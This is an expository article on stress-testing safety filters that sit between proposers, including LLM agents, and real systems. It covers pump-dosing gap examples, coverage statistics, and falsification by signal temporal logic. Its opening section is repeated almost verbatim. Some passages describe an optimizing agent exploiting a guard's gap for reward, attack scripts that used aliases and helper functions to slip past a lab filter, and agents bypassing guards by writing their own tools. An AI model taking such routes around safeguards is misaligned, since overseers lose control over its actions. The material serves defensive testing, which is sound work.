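# Stress-testing deterministic safety filters against optimizing proposal generators

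## Safety filters, proposers and the problem of untested rules

A safety filter, or guard, is fixed code that sits between a source of proposed actions and the system that carries them out. It accepts, changes or rejects each proposal. Engineers use filters when they cannot verify the source, which may be a human pilot, a neural network steering a robot, or a large language model (LLM) running laboratory equipment.

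The arrangement has four parts. The *proposer* is whatever generates the actions, whether a controller, a learned policy, a language model or a search algorithm. The *filter* checks them. The *system* is the thing acted on, such as an aircraft, a pump or a company's files. The *specification* is a precise statement of what must never or must always happen in the system. Someone has to write it independently of the filter's rules, because otherwise there is nothing to test those rules against.

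Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, describe a filter that saved an aircraft. In May 2016 a student pilot in an F-16 passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the plane fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System detected the coming impact, rolled the wings level and pulled up. In the paper's scheme, the pilot is the proposer and supplies a desired input. The filter takes that input and the aircraft's state, and passes on an actual input as close to the desired one as safety allows. The filter does not depend on who or what is flying, so engineers can verify it once and change the controller without repeating the work.

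In *The Safety Filter*, Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023) divide the filter into a monitor that judges whether a proposal is safe, an intervention scheme that replaces or alters unsafe proposals, and a fallback policy that can keep the system safe on its own. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) uses the same three parts.

Filters come in a few main forms. Some switch control to a simpler backup controller when danger is near, as the F-16's does. Others block unsafe actions. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes "shields" that mask or reject unsafe actions before they reach the environment, and *APEXA* (2026), an LLM system for an X-ray facility, runs five fixed checks before any motor command. A filter may also correct a command by the smallest amount that makes it safe. For software agents, meaning LLMs that call programs and services, a filter is often a list of policy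 rules on those calls. *ActPlane* (2026) gives plain pattern matching on each call as an example, which the coding agents Claude Code and Codex both support.

Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, ask that identical inputs always produce identical outputs, so that an auditor with the recorded inputs can reproduce every decision. A filter can be deterministic in this sense and still pass a proposal at one moment and reject it at the next, because its inputs can include the time and the history as well as the proposal. Sharma and Shah (2026), in *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)*, want determinism at the boundary where a model's output turns into a real effect, and they treat everything on the model's side of that boundary as a proposal rather than a command.

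A deterministic filter can still enforce the wrong rule, and it will repeat the mistake every time the same circumstances recur. This helps testers, who can reproduce a failure on demand, but it equally helps anyone exploiting the mistake. Some filters come with mathematical guarantees. Hobbs and colleagues point out that a guarantee derived from a model of the system no longer holds when the real system departs far enough from the model.

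### A rule and a specification that differ

In a hypothetical example, a program proposes doses for a pump that delivers a drug into a patient's line. The pump's guard rejects any single dose above 10 mL and any dose that would bring the total for the current clock hour above 30 mL. The total resets to zero at the start of each clock hour. The specification, written by the hospital's pharmacists, allows the patient at most 30 mL in any 60 minutes.

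These sound like the same limit. Suppose the program proposes three full doses just before 11:00 and three more from 11:00 on.

| Time | Dose proposed | Clock-hour total | Guard's answer | Delivered in the last 60 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:57 | 10 mL | 10 mL | accept | 10 mL |
| 10:58 | 10 mL | 20 mL | accept | 20 mL |
| 10:59 | 10 mL | 30 mL | accept | 30 mL |
| 11:00 | 10 mL | 10 mL | accept | 40 mL |
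| 11:01 | 10 mL | 20 mL | accept | 50 mL |
| 11:02 | 10 mL | 30 mL | accept | 60 mL |

The patient gets 60 mL in five minutes, and the violation begins with the fourth dose, yet every answer in the table is correct by the guard's rules. The guard does limit the total in any 60 minutes, but that limit is 60 mL, twice what the pharmacists allowed, because a 60-minute period can touch two clock hours.

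A *gap* is a sequence of proposals that leads to a violation of the specification even though the filter handles it as designed. This excludes ordinary bugs. If the guard's program added 10 and 10 and got 15, a programmer would find the error by comparing the code with its design. That comparison cannot find the fault at 11:00, because the code matches the design.

The pump's gap is a *temporal gap*, in which each step is acceptable when the guard checks it but the order, timing or accumulation of steps causes a violation. To fix this, the guard only needs to keep a log of doses and, before each new one, add up everything from the last 60 minutes.

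Now suppose the manufacturer makes that repair and a nurse connects a second pump, with its own repaired guard, to the same line. Each pump may deliver 30 mL in any 60 minutes, so the patient can receive 60 mL again. This is a *compositional gap*, in which each task, rule or component is acceptable alone and the violation comes from their combination. Neither guard is wrong about its own pump. Neither receives the other pump's doses as input, so no amount of care in writing either guard's arithmetic would help. (With the unrepaired guards the two gaps stack, and the line can carry 120 mL within minutes.)

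Guards on software have the same two problems. Kaptein and colleagues describe an agent that may read a company database and send email. Each action is harmless alone, but sending email after reading the database may leak confidential data, and checking each step separately would not catch this. Their compositional case is a bank where one agent works on the advisory side, another works on the trading side, and a rule bars deal information from crossing between them. The advisory agent reads about a pending deal and delegates a task to the trading agent. The reply can leave the advisory agent with both restricted data and trading-side information, though neither agent has broken a rule that applies to it alone.

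Part of the cause is that designers restrict what a rule can take as input. According to Kaptein and colleagues, ordinary access control uses the agent's identity and the type of action and ignores everything that happened earlier. *The Auton Agentic AI Framework* (Cao, Chang and colleagues, 2026) defines permitted actions as those that pass every test on a list, where each test takes one action and returns yes or no. A rule in that form could state the pump's 10 mL limit but not its hourly limit, because it has no record of earlier doses.

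*Sapien* (2026) treats a policy as a condition on whole sequences of calls and results. The ideal policy would allow every sequence that suits the user's task and deny the rest. How close a real policy can come depends on what its rule language can express, and the paper argues that the language needs memory. An agent handling a refund, for example, learns the right recipient and amount only after it has read the transaction history, so no rule fixed beforehand can specify them. Memory closes many temporal gaps but helps less with compositional ones unless the components share it. The pump's clock-hour total shows that a guard with memory can still store the wrong information.

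What counts as a gap depends on the specification, and people can disagree about that. Wang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code*, built a filter between an LLM agent and a trapped-ion laboratory, where lasers and electric fields hold and manipulate single charged atoms. The filter runs each script the agent writes in a simulator and compares every hardware operation with the operator's limits for each device. It checks only the outputs that the script commands, not values left over from earlier runs. When several channels drive one beam, the filter limits their combined power only if the operator has set such a limit.

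These closely resemble the pump's two problems. The authors class them as deliberate divisions of responsibility rather than faults, because the filter guarantees only that no script drives a declared device past its set limit. That is a fair description of the filter. But if the specification were "the total power on this beam stays below a given value", a missing combined bound would still be a gap, whoever was responsible for writing it.

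### Why cooperative trials test so little

People usually gain confidence in a guard by running the system for a while and seeing whether anything goes wrong. This can leave rules untested, because the proposer in such a trial is normally *cooperative*, meaning it tries to do its task within the rules. For example, if the pump's program proposes 5 mL every half hour, the clock-hour total never passes 10 mL. The trial could last a month without one refusal, and nobody would notice if the 30 mL rule were missing.

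*Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) uses the term *filter-inactive set* for the states in which a filter leaves the proposed control unchanged. A trial that stays inside that set runs exactly as it would with no filter installed, so it provides no evidence about how the filter intervenes. Designers want the set to be large because needless interference is a nuisance, but a larger set also means that ordinary use tests the filter less. Hobbs and colleagues report that the designers of the F-16 system wanted it to act only with less than 1.5 seconds left to avoid a crash, by which time an alert pilot would already have pulled up.

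The arithmetic is simple. Suppose one proposal in 1,000 comes near enough to a particular rule to trigger it, and suppose proposals are independent. The chance that 500 proposals all miss the rule is

0.999^500 ≈ 0.61.

So about 61% of trials of that length never test the rule. A guard with 20 such rules would have about 12 left untested on average. It takes about 3,000 proposals to reduce the chance of missing a single rule to 5%. These figures are probably optimistic, since real proposals come in runs of similar ones. Five hundred repetitions of one routine task may provide little more information than a handful of independent proposals.

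*Guard coverage* is the share of a filter's rules, boundaries and state-dependent branches that a test has exercised. For the original pump guard, a reasonable list of these has seven items: a dose below, at and above 10 mL; an hourly total below, at and above 30 mL; and the reset of a nonzero total. The program that requests 5 mL every half hour exercises three of the seven.

Low coverage is a clear warning. High coverage is weaker evidence than it looks, because exercising a rule is different from exercising its flaw. Take this morning's worth of proposals:

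- 9:00, 5 mL (accepted)
- 9:10, 10 mL (accepted)
- 9:15, 11 mL (rejected, over the single-dose limit)
- 9:20, 10 mL (accepted)
- 9:30, 5 mL (accepted, bringing the hour to exactly 30 mL)
- 9:40, 5 mL (rejected, over the hourly limit)
- 10:15, 5 mL (accepted after the reset)

All seven items are now covered, each answer matches the design, and the patient never receives more than 30 mL in 60 minutes. Despite this full coverage, the trial has not exposed the gap, which appears only with heavy dosing on both sides of the same reset. If one hour in 1,000 ends with three full doses in its last minutes, one in 1,000 begins with three, and the two are independent, the combination occurs at one reset in a million, or about once every 114 years on average at 24 resets a day. A patient in severe pain at 10:57 is quite likely to be in severe pain at 11:02, so in a real ward the two would hardly be independent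 and the wait could be far shorter, but the trial cannot show whether it is.

The ion-trap filter shows the same separation in real data. Wang and colleagues ran 631 realistic calibration scripts through it, and it approved all of them, which is good evidence that it does not obstruct normal work. In a campaign totaling 1,932 scripts, they also attacked the filter with scripts written to get past it, and some succeeded. Every successful attack used indirect code, such as an alias or a chain of helper functions. None of the 631 ordinary scripts did, so testing more ordinary scripts would have been unlikely to expose the weakness.

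Adversarial tests of this kind are still uncommon for safety filters on laboratory machines. *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors* (2026) describes an LLM controlling a machine that coats mirrors, and reports that nobody has tested the machine's safety layer against deliberate attempts to break it. *Lightfall* (2026), a control platform for X-ray beamlines, lists tests with adversarial prompts as ongoing work.

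### Three kinds of proposer

The type of proposer therefore matters, because a cooperative one rarely tests the filter. An *optimizing proposer* searches for actions that score well on some objective, which might be either of two quite different ones.

Reward is one reason a proposer may find gaps in a filter's rules. Suppose a learning algorithm controls the pump and earns a point for every minute in which the patient reports little pain. Giving more drug earns more points, at least for a while. The algorithm learns by trial and error that the guard refuses a fourth full dose at 10:50 and accepts one at 11:00, and its policy drifts towards bunching doses around the hour. Its objective does not include the 30 mL limit, so it violates the limit as a by-product of earning more points.

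This is close to how engineers deliberately use filters. Hsu and colleagues show that, with a perfect filter in place, a designer can optimise the task policy without regard to safety, because the filtered system cannot fail whatever the policy commands. They add that nobody can compute such a filter for most robots of practical interest. With an imperfect filter, the same optimisation will tend to exploit any gap that raises the reward. Cao and colleagues propose to train software agents by reinforcement learning within their framework of single-action tests, hoping to get strategies that appear in no existing training data. Some of these strategies could well be violations that no single-action test can express.

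The other objective is the violation itself. In *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Corso, Moss and colleagues (2021) describe the standard set-up, in which an adversary chooses disturbances to drive a simulated system out of its specification. They call the search *falsification* and a disturbance sequence that succeeds a *counterexample*. Their adversary acts through the environment, for instance by controlling other road users. To test a filter, the adversary chooses the proposals instead. For the pump, it could try to maximise the largest volume delivered in any 60 minutes. That volume rises through 40 and 50 mL as the search gets closer to a violation, and having such a score makes the search far quicker than waiting to find a violation by chance. The usual form of this score is called *robustness*.

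A reward-seeking proposer finds gaps that increase its particular reward and may miss others. A violation-seeking proposer can find gaps that no deployed controller would have reason to exploit.

It is tempting to dismiss that last group as harmless. I think two considerations count against doing so.

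## Safety filters, proposers and the problem of untested rules

A safety filter, or guard, is fixed code that sits between a source of proposed actions and the system that carries them out. It accepts, changes or rejects each proposal. Engineers use filters when they cannot verify the source, which may be a human pilot, a neural network steering a robot, or a large language model (LLM) running laboratory equipment.

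The arrangement has four parts. The *proposer* generates actions and can be a controller, a learned policy, a language model or a search algorithm. The *filter* checks those actions. The *system* is what the actions affect, such as an aircraft, a pump or a company's files. The *specification* states precisely what must never or must always happen in the system. It has to be written independently of the filter's rules so that the rules can be tested against it.

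*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a filter that saved an F-16 in May 2016. A student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the plane fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System detected the coming impact, rolled the wings level and pulled up. In the paper's scheme, the pilot is the proposer and supplies a desired input. The filter combines that input with the state of the aircraft and passes on an input as close to the desired one as safety allows. The filter does not depend on who or what is flying, so engineers need not verify it again when they change the controller.

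Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023), in *The Safety Filter*, divide a safety filter into a monitor that judges whether a proposal is safe, an intervention scheme that replaces or alters unsafe proposals, and a fallback policy that can keep the system safe on its own. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) uses the same three parts.

Filters come in a few main forms. Some switch control to a simpler backup controller when danger is near, as the F-16's does. Others block unsafe actions. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes "shields" that mask or reject such actions before they reach the environment, and *APEXA* (2026), an LLM system for an X-ray facility, runs five fixed checks before any motor command. Some filters instead correct a command by the smallest amount that makes it safe. For software agents, which are LLMs that call programs and services, a filter is often a list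 of policy rules on those calls. *ActPlane* (2026) gives the example of plain pattern matching on each call, which the coding agents Claude Code and Codex support.

Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, ask that identical inputs always produce identical outputs, so that an auditor with the recorded inputs can reproduce every decision. The same proposal may still pass at one moment and fail at the next, because the inputs can also include the time and the history. Sharma and Shah (2026), in *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)*, want determinism at the boundary where a model's output turns into a real effect, and they treat everything on the model's side as a proposal rather than a command.

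A deterministic filter can still enforce the wrong rule. If it contains a mistake, it repeats that mistake whenever the same circumstances recur, so testers can reproduce the failure on demand, as can anyone exploiting it. Some filters come with mathematical guarantees, but Hobbs and colleagues point out that a guarantee derived from a model of the system no longer holds when the real system differs enough from the model.

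### A rule and a specification that differ

In an invented example, a program proposes doses for a pump that delivers a drug into a patient's line. The pump's guard rejects any single dose above 10 mL and any dose that would bring the total for the current clock hour above 30 mL. The total resets to zero at 10:00, 11:00 and so on. The specification, which the hospital's pharmacists wrote, allows the patient at most 30 mL in any 60 minutes.

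These sound like the same limit. Suppose the program proposes three full doses just before 11:00 and three more from 11:00 on.

| Time | Dose proposed | Clock-hour total | Guard's answer | Delivered in the last 60 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:57 | 10 mL | 10 mL | accept | 10 mL |
| 10:58 | 10 mL | 20 mL | accept | 20 mL |
| 10:59 | 10 mL | 30 mL | accept | 30 mL |
| 11:00 | 10 mL | 10 mL | accept | 40 mL |
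| 11:01 | 10 mL | 20 mL | accept | 50 mL |
| 11:02 | 10 mL | 30 mL | accept | 60 mL |

The patient gets 60 mL in five minutes, and the violation begins with the fourth dose, yet every answer in the table is correct by the guard's rules. Any 60-minute period touches at most two clock hours, so the guard does limit the total in that period, but the limit is 60 mL, twice what the pharmacists allowed.

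A *gap* is a sequence of proposals that the filter handles as designed but that still leads to a violation of the specification. The definition excludes ordinary bugs, such as the guard's program adding 10 and 10 and getting 15. A programmer would find that error by comparing the code with its design, but the same comparison cannot find the fault at 11:00, because the code matches the design.

The pump's gap is a *temporal gap*, in which each step is acceptable when the guard checks it but the order, timing or accumulation of steps causes a violation. It is fairly easy to repair by having the guard log each dose and, before each new one, add up the doses from the last 60 minutes.

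Now suppose the manufacturer makes that repair and a nurse connects a second pump, with its own repaired guard, to the same line. Each pump may deliver 30 mL in any 60 minutes, so the patient can receive 60 mL again. This is a *compositional gap*, in which each task, rule or component is acceptable alone and the violation comes from their combination. Neither guard is wrong about its own pump. Neither receives the other pump's doses as input, so no amount of care with either guard's arithmetic would help. (With the unrepaired guards the two gaps stack, and the line can carry 120 mL within minutes.)

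Guards on software have the same problems. Kaptein and colleagues give the case of an agent that may read a company database and may also send email. Each action is harmless alone, but sending email after reading the database may leak confidential data, and checking each step separately would not reveal the problem. In their compositional case, a bank has an advisory agent and a trading agent, and a rule that keeps deal information from passing between them. The advisory agent reads about a pending deal and delegates a task to the trading agent. The trading agent's reply may contain related information, which the advisory agent then holds alongside the restricted data, though neither agent has broken a rule that applies to it alone.

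Part of the cause is what designers allow a rule to take as input. In Kaptein and colleagues' analysis, ordinary access control uses the agent's identity and the type of action and ignores earlier events. *The Auton Agentic AI Framework* (Cao, Chang and colleagues, 2026) defines the permitted actions as those that pass every test on a list, where each test takes one action and returns yes or no. A rule in that form could express the pump's 10 mL limit but not its hourly limit, because it has no record of earlier doses.

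*Sapien* (2026) treats a policy as a condition on whole sequences of calls and results. The ideal policy would allow every sequence that suits the user's task and deny the rest. How close a real policy can get depends on what its rule language can express, and *Sapien* argues that the language needs memory. For example, an agent handling a refund learns the right recipient and amount only after reading the transaction history, so a rule fixed beforehand cannot specify them. Memory closes many temporal gaps, but it helps less with compositional gaps unless the components share it. A guard with memory can also track the wrong quantity, as the pump's clock-hour total shows.

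Whether something counts as a gap depends on the specification, and people can disagree about that. *A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code* (Wang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter between an LLM agent and a trapped-ion laboratory, where lasers and electric fields hold and manipulate single charged atoms. The filter runs each of the agent's scripts in a simulator and compares the hardware operations with limits that the operator has set for each device. It checks only the outputs that the script commands, so it ignores values left over from earlier runs. Several channels can drive one beam, and the filter limits their combined power only if the operator has set a limit for it.

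These closely resemble the pump's two problems. The paper classes them as deliberate divisions of responsibility, not faults, because the filter guarantees only that no script drives a declared device past its set limit. That describes the filter fairly, but a missing combined bound would still be a gap under a specification such as "the total power on this beam stays below a given value", whoever was responsible for writing the bound.

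### Why cooperative trials test so little

People usually gain confidence in a guard by running the system for a while and seeing whether anything goes wrong. This can miss faults in the guard because the proposer in such a trial is normally *cooperative*, meaning it tries to do its task within the rules. If the pump's program proposes 5 mL every half hour, for example, the clock-hour total never passes 10 mL. The trial could last a month without a refusal, and the 30 mL rule could be missing without anyone noticing.

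*Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) defines a filter's *filter-inactive set* as the states in which it leaves the proposed control unchanged. A trial that stays inside this set is identical to one with no filter installed, so it provides no evidence about how the filter intervenes. Designers want the set to be large because needless interventions are a nuisance, but enlarging it also means that ordinary use tests the filter less. Hobbs and colleagues report that the designers of the F-16 system wanted it to act only when less than 1.5 seconds remained to avoid a crash, by which time an alert pilot would already have pulled up.

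The arithmetic is simple. Suppose one proposal in 1,000 comes near enough to a particular rule to trigger it, and suppose proposals are independent. The chance that 500 proposals all miss the rule is

0.999^500 ≈ 0.61.

About 61% of trials of that length never test the rule. For a guard with 20 such rules, a trial would leave about 12 untested on average. Reducing the chance of missing any one rule to 5% takes about 3,000 proposals. These figures probably overstate how much a trial covers, since real proposals come in runs of similar ones. Five hundred repetitions of one routine task may provide little more information than a handful of independent proposals.

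*Guard coverage* is the share of a filter's rules, boundaries and state-dependent branches that a test has exercised. For the original pump guard, a reasonable list has seven items: a dose below, at and above 10 mL, an hourly total below, at and above 30 mL, and the reset of a nonzero total. The program that requests 5 mL every half hour exercises three of the seven.

Low coverage is a clear warning. High coverage is weaker evidence than it looks, because exercising a rule is different from exercising its flaw. Take the following morning of proposals:

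- 9:00, 5 mL (accepted)
- 9:10, 10 mL (accepted)
- 9:15, 11 mL (rejected, over the single-dose limit)
- 9:20, 10 mL (accepted)
- 9:30, 5 mL (accepted, bringing the hour to exactly 30 mL)
- 9:40, 5 mL (rejected, over the hourly limit)
- 10:15, 5 mL (accepted after the reset)

This sequence covers all seven items and each answer matches the design, but the patient never receives more than 30 mL in 60 minutes, so the test misses the gap. Finding it requires heavy dosing on both sides of the same reset. If one hour in 1,000 ends with three full doses in its last minutes, one in 1,000 begins with three, and the two are independent, the combination occurs at one reset in a million. At 24 resets a day, the average wait is about 114 years. In a real ward, the two are unlikely to be independent, because a patient in severe pain at 10:57 is likely to be in severe pain at 11:02. The wait could therefore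 be far shorter, but there is no way to tell from the trial.

The ion-trap filter shows the same separation in real data. Wang and colleagues ran 631 realistic calibration scripts through it, and it approved every one, which is good evidence that it does not obstruct normal work. They also attacked it with scripts written to get past it, in a campaign of 1,932 scripts, and some of the attacks succeeded. Every successful attack used indirect code, such as an alias or a chain of helper functions. None of the 631 ordinary scripts contained such code, so testing more ordinary scripts would probably not have exposed the weakness.

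Wang and colleagues believe theirs is the first systematic attack on a filter deployed on laboratory control hardware. *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors* (2026) describes an LLM that controls a mirror-coating machine, and states that the safety layer has not been tested against deliberate attempts to break it. *Lightfall* (2026), a control platform for X-ray beamlines, lists tests under adversarial prompts, as opposed to cooperative use, among its ongoing work.

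### Three kinds of proposer

A cooperative proposer rarely tests the filter. An *optimizing proposer* searches for actions that score well on some objective, and it matters a great deal whether that objective is a reward or the violation itself.

Suppose a learning algorithm controls the pump and receives a reward of one point for every minute in which the patient reports little pain. More drug means more points, at least for a while. The algorithm learns by trial and error that the guard blocks a fourth full dose at 10:50 but allows one at 11:00, and its policy drifts towards bunching doses around the hour. Its objective doesn't include the 30 mL limit, and it violates that limit as a by-product of following a schedule that increases its reward.

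Engineers deliberately use filters in much this way. Hsu and colleagues show that with a perfect filter, a designer can optimise the task policy without regard to safety, because the filtered system cannot fail whatever the policy commands. They add that computing such a filter is infeasible for most robots of practical interest. If the filter is imperfect, training will tend to select for any unsafe behaviour that the filter permits and that raises the reward. Cao and colleagues propose to train software agents by reinforcement learning within their framework of single-action tests, and they hope this will produce strategies that appear in no existing training data. Some of those strategies could well be violations that no single-action test can express.

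A violation-seeking proposer has no task other than finding violations. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2021) describes the standard set-up, in which an adversary chooses disturbances to drive a simulated system out of its specification. The survey calls this search *falsification* and a disturbance sequence that succeeds a *counterexample*. Its adversary acts through the environment, for instance through the behaviour of other road users, whereas an adversary testing a filter chooses the proposals. For the pump, it could try to maximise the largest volume delivered in any 60 minutes. That volume rises as the search gets closer to a violation, and using a score of this kind (usually robustness) can make the search much faster than random sampling.

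A reward-seeking proposer finds gaps that increase its reward and may miss others. A violation-seeking one can also find gaps that no deployed controller would have reason to enter. Those gaps still seem to matter, because the main attraction of a filter is that it works with any controller, and people do replace controllers. Cooperative proposers also go wrong. Wang and colleagues assume that their agent is not malicious, but that it may still issue unsafe commands because its reasoning fails or because a log or error message contained hostile text.

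*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) gives a lower bound on the expected loss when an adversary may be trying to get past a guard. Let α be the probability that an adversary is behind a given use, σ the probability that this adversary then gets a forbidden output past the guard, and λ the least loss such an output causes. If no loss is negative, the expected loss is at least α × σ × λ. This bound does not depend on the guard's average error on ordinary outputs, so that error can be tiny while the expected loss is large. The paper also cautions testers that σ = 0 for one adversary does not show that the guard is sound, because another adversary may get a forbidden output through.

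### What the proposer controls

All of this assumes that the proposer controls its proposals, including their order and timing, but not the sensors, the filter's code or the actuators that carry out approved actions. The proposer may learn from the filter's answers, and some filters make that easy (*Sapien* returns feedback on every denial). It may also change the real state of the system through approved actions, but it cannot make a sensor report a false state.

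Corrupted sensor data needs separate treatment because a good rule gives no protection against it and can even make matters worse. A search over proposals would not find the resulting failures. *ConfGuard* (2026), a guard for LLM agents that plan machine maintenance, holds the agent to the decision that a reference policy derives from sensor data. If an attack on the sensors passes the guard's input check, the guard enforces the corrupted decision, and its retry loop makes the planner comply even if it would have hedged. The corruption can also be accidental. Hobbs and colleagues note that a fault in the navigation unit could make the F-16 system roll the plane upside down and pull it into the ground, which is why the system runs integrity tests on its inputs. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, lists fresh state estimates with justified error bounds among the things a filter needs, and *Runtime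 Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026) treats false measurements in mobile networks as a separate problem.

The assumption about the filter's code and the actuators excludes bypasses. An agent that can write programs might write its own function for sending email and never call the guarded one. This is not a gap under the definition above, because the filter never handled the proposal, but it is still a real danger. Wang and colleagues found that a scan of the laboratory's code repository could run an agent-written file before the filter had reviewed it. Kaptein and colleagues concede that, for agents that can run code, the premise that every action passes through the guard is "an architectural assumption, not a proven invariant". An auditor has to check that premise separately, by looking for other routes to the hardware or the data.

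## A simulated automatic transmission: how the search for violations works

Researchers often test falsification methods on a simulated car with an automatic transmission. A controller picks one of four gears based on the throttle, the brake, the engine load, the engine speed and the car's speed, and the tester controls only the throttle and the brake. The model has no safety filter, but the search has the same form as a search for gaps in the pump's guard. The tester chooses a sequence of inputs, a simulator computes how the system responds, and a specification determines whether the result is acceptable.

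Engineers use falsification when a system is too large or complex for an exhaustive proof. One input is enough to show that the system violates its specification, so the effort goes into finding one. Waga (2020) estimates in *Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Robustness-Guided Black-Box Checking* that one run of a self-driving car simulator takes at least several seconds, so researchers compare methods mainly by how many simulations they need.

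### Turning a requirement into a score

Random trial and error needs only a yes or no after each run. Most faster methods also need to know how close the run came to a violation, and signal temporal logic (STL), a formal language for requirements on quantities that change over time, can supply that number. Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak (2026), in *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems*, build STL formulas from simple comparisons, "not", "and" and "until", and derive the other operators from those. Each form has a rule for its robustness at a given moment:

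| Form | When it holds | Robustness |
|---|---|---|
| speed ≤ 120 | the speed is at most 120 | 120 − speed |
| not A | A fails | A's robustness with the sign reversed |
| A and B | both hold | the smaller of the two |
| A or B | at least one holds | the larger of the two |
| always A, from *a* to *b* seconds | A holds throughout that window | A's lowest robustness in the window |
| eventually A, from *a* to *b* seconds | A holds at some moment in the window | A's highest robustness in the window |

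"A until B" requires B to hold at some moment in the window and A to hold up to then. The value for each moment in the window is the smaller of B's robustness at that moment and A's lowest robustness up to then. The formula's score is the highest of these values. For any formula, a positive score means the run satisfies it and a negative score means the run violates it.

One standard requirement for the transmission, AT1, limits the car's speed to 120 during the first 20 seconds. In STL it reads "always, from 0 to 20 seconds, speed ≤ 120". The comparison scores 120 − speed at each moment and "always" takes the lowest of those scores, so

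robustness = 120 − (highest speed in the first 20 seconds).

Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues show two runs. In the first, the speed peaks at 119.6 within the window, which gives a robustness of about +0.4. The car passes 120 shortly after the window closes. In the second, the speed reaches 120.2 at 20 seconds and the robustness is about −0.2, so this run is a counterexample. A pass-or-fail test would give the first run the same result as a run in which the car stays parked, which has a robustness of +120.

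The pump's specification converts to a robustness value in the same way. This value is 30 minus the largest volume delivered in any 60-minute period, so the six full doses around 11:00 give −30.

A requirement of the form "if A then B" means the same as "not A, or B", so its robustness is the larger of B's robustness and A's robustness with the sign reversed. A run can therefore score well because A never happened. *RTAMT* (Yamaguchi, Hoxha and Ničković, 2025) describes a program that computes robustness. One of its examples is the requirement that whenever a request signal reaches 3, a grant signal reaches 3 within five seconds. A run with no request scores +1, although it provides no information about how the system answers requests. A cooperative trial that never triggers a guard's rule has the same problem. The program also supports a version of STL that separates inputs from outputs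 and gives a run with no request an infinite score, which makes it easy to spot.

### From curves to ten numbers

A throttle curve has a value at every instant, which is too many values for a search algorithm to choose directly. Testers therefore set the curve at a few *control points* and use a formula to fill in the rest. For AT1, Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues use 50-second runs with seven evenly spaced control points for the throttle and three for the brake. Throttle values range from 0 to 100 and brake values from 0 to 325. A smooth curve joins the points, so ten numbers specify the inputs for a whole run.

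The run that peaked at 119.6 used the list (100, 100, 100, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0). The first seven numbers set full throttle at 0, 8.3 and 16.7 seconds and none from 25 seconds on, and the last three set no braking. The throttle starts to fall after 16.7 seconds, so the car gains speed a little more slowly near the end of the window and is still just short of 120 when the window closes. Full throttle at all seven points produces the counterexample.

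The choice of control points limits what any search can find. Three brake points in 50 seconds cannot represent two quick taps on the pedal. If a tester described each day of pumping as 24 hourly amounts, each spread evenly over its hour, and the guard capped every hour at 30 mL, no schedule could deliver more than 30 mL in any 60 minutes. Even a perfect search would then miss the gap at 11:00.

Adding control points allows more input shapes, but the search space grows exponentially with their number. Corso and colleagues describe a compromise in which an outer loop varies how finely the input divides time and an inner loop searches for the best input at that setting. *Fast Falsification of Hybrid Systems using Probabilistically Adaptive Input*, a 2018 paper, gives a reason to start with coarse inputs. Its method is based on the observation that simple, coarse signals either solve typical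 falsification problems at once or need only small changes to do so.

### Choosing the next input

*Simulated annealing* is a random walk that favours low robustness. From a starting list of ten numbers, it repeats four steps:

1. Change the current list at random to get a candidate.
2. Simulate the candidate and compute its robustness. If this is negative, stop.
3. If the candidate scores lower than the current list, move to it.
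4. If it scores higher by an amount *d*, move to it anyway with probability e^(−βd).

The number β usually rises during the search. For a candidate that is worse by 1, the chance of moving is 37% when β is 1 and less than 1% when β is 5. Early moves to worse candidates let the walk leave places where every small change makes the score worse. Input limits complicate the first step, because a random change may push the brake below zero. Corso and colleagues' fix is to pick a random direction, work out how far the list can move that way before it hits a limit, and draw a step from within that range.

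Annealing keeps only its current position and discards the results of earlier runs. *Bayesian optimization* uses all the runs to fit a statistical model, usually a Gaussian process, which predicts the robustness of an untried input and the uncertainty of that prediction. A selection rule then picks the next input to simulate. Suppose the model predicts +5 for one input, with a standard deviation of 1, and +8 for another, with a standard deviation of 6. The second looks safer on average, but its chance of scoring below zero is about 9%, against less than one in a million for the first. A rule designed to find violations would pick the second.

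The fit relies on assumptions about how smoothly robustness varies with the input. In *Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments*, Elimelech, Lahijanian and colleagues (2024) point out that people often choose these assumptions for ease of computation, and that performance can drop sharply when a specification has many parts. The assumptions would probably also suit a hard filter poorly, because its output jumps when a proposal crosses a limit.

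A *surrogate* is an approximation of the system that takes very little compute to run. ARIsTEO, a tool for models that take hours to simulate, runs the real model once and fits a surrogate formula that predicts the next output from a few recent inputs and outputs. It then searches for an input that makes the surrogate violate the requirement and tests that input on the real model. If the real model also violates the requirement, the search ends. If not, the surrogate was wrong for that input, so ARIsTEO adds the new run to its data, refits the surrogate and repeats the search.

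FlexiFal works in a similar loop with a decision tree, which sorts inputs into groups by a series of thresholds and predicts a robustness for each group. The tool picks a group with a negative prediction, or the one closest to zero if none is negative, and simulates inputs from it. The conditions that define the group also serve as an explanation, such as "early throttle above 90 and early brake below 20". *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) describes this method and another that searches a neural network surrogate with the algorithms researchers use to fool image classifiers.

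### When one signal hides another

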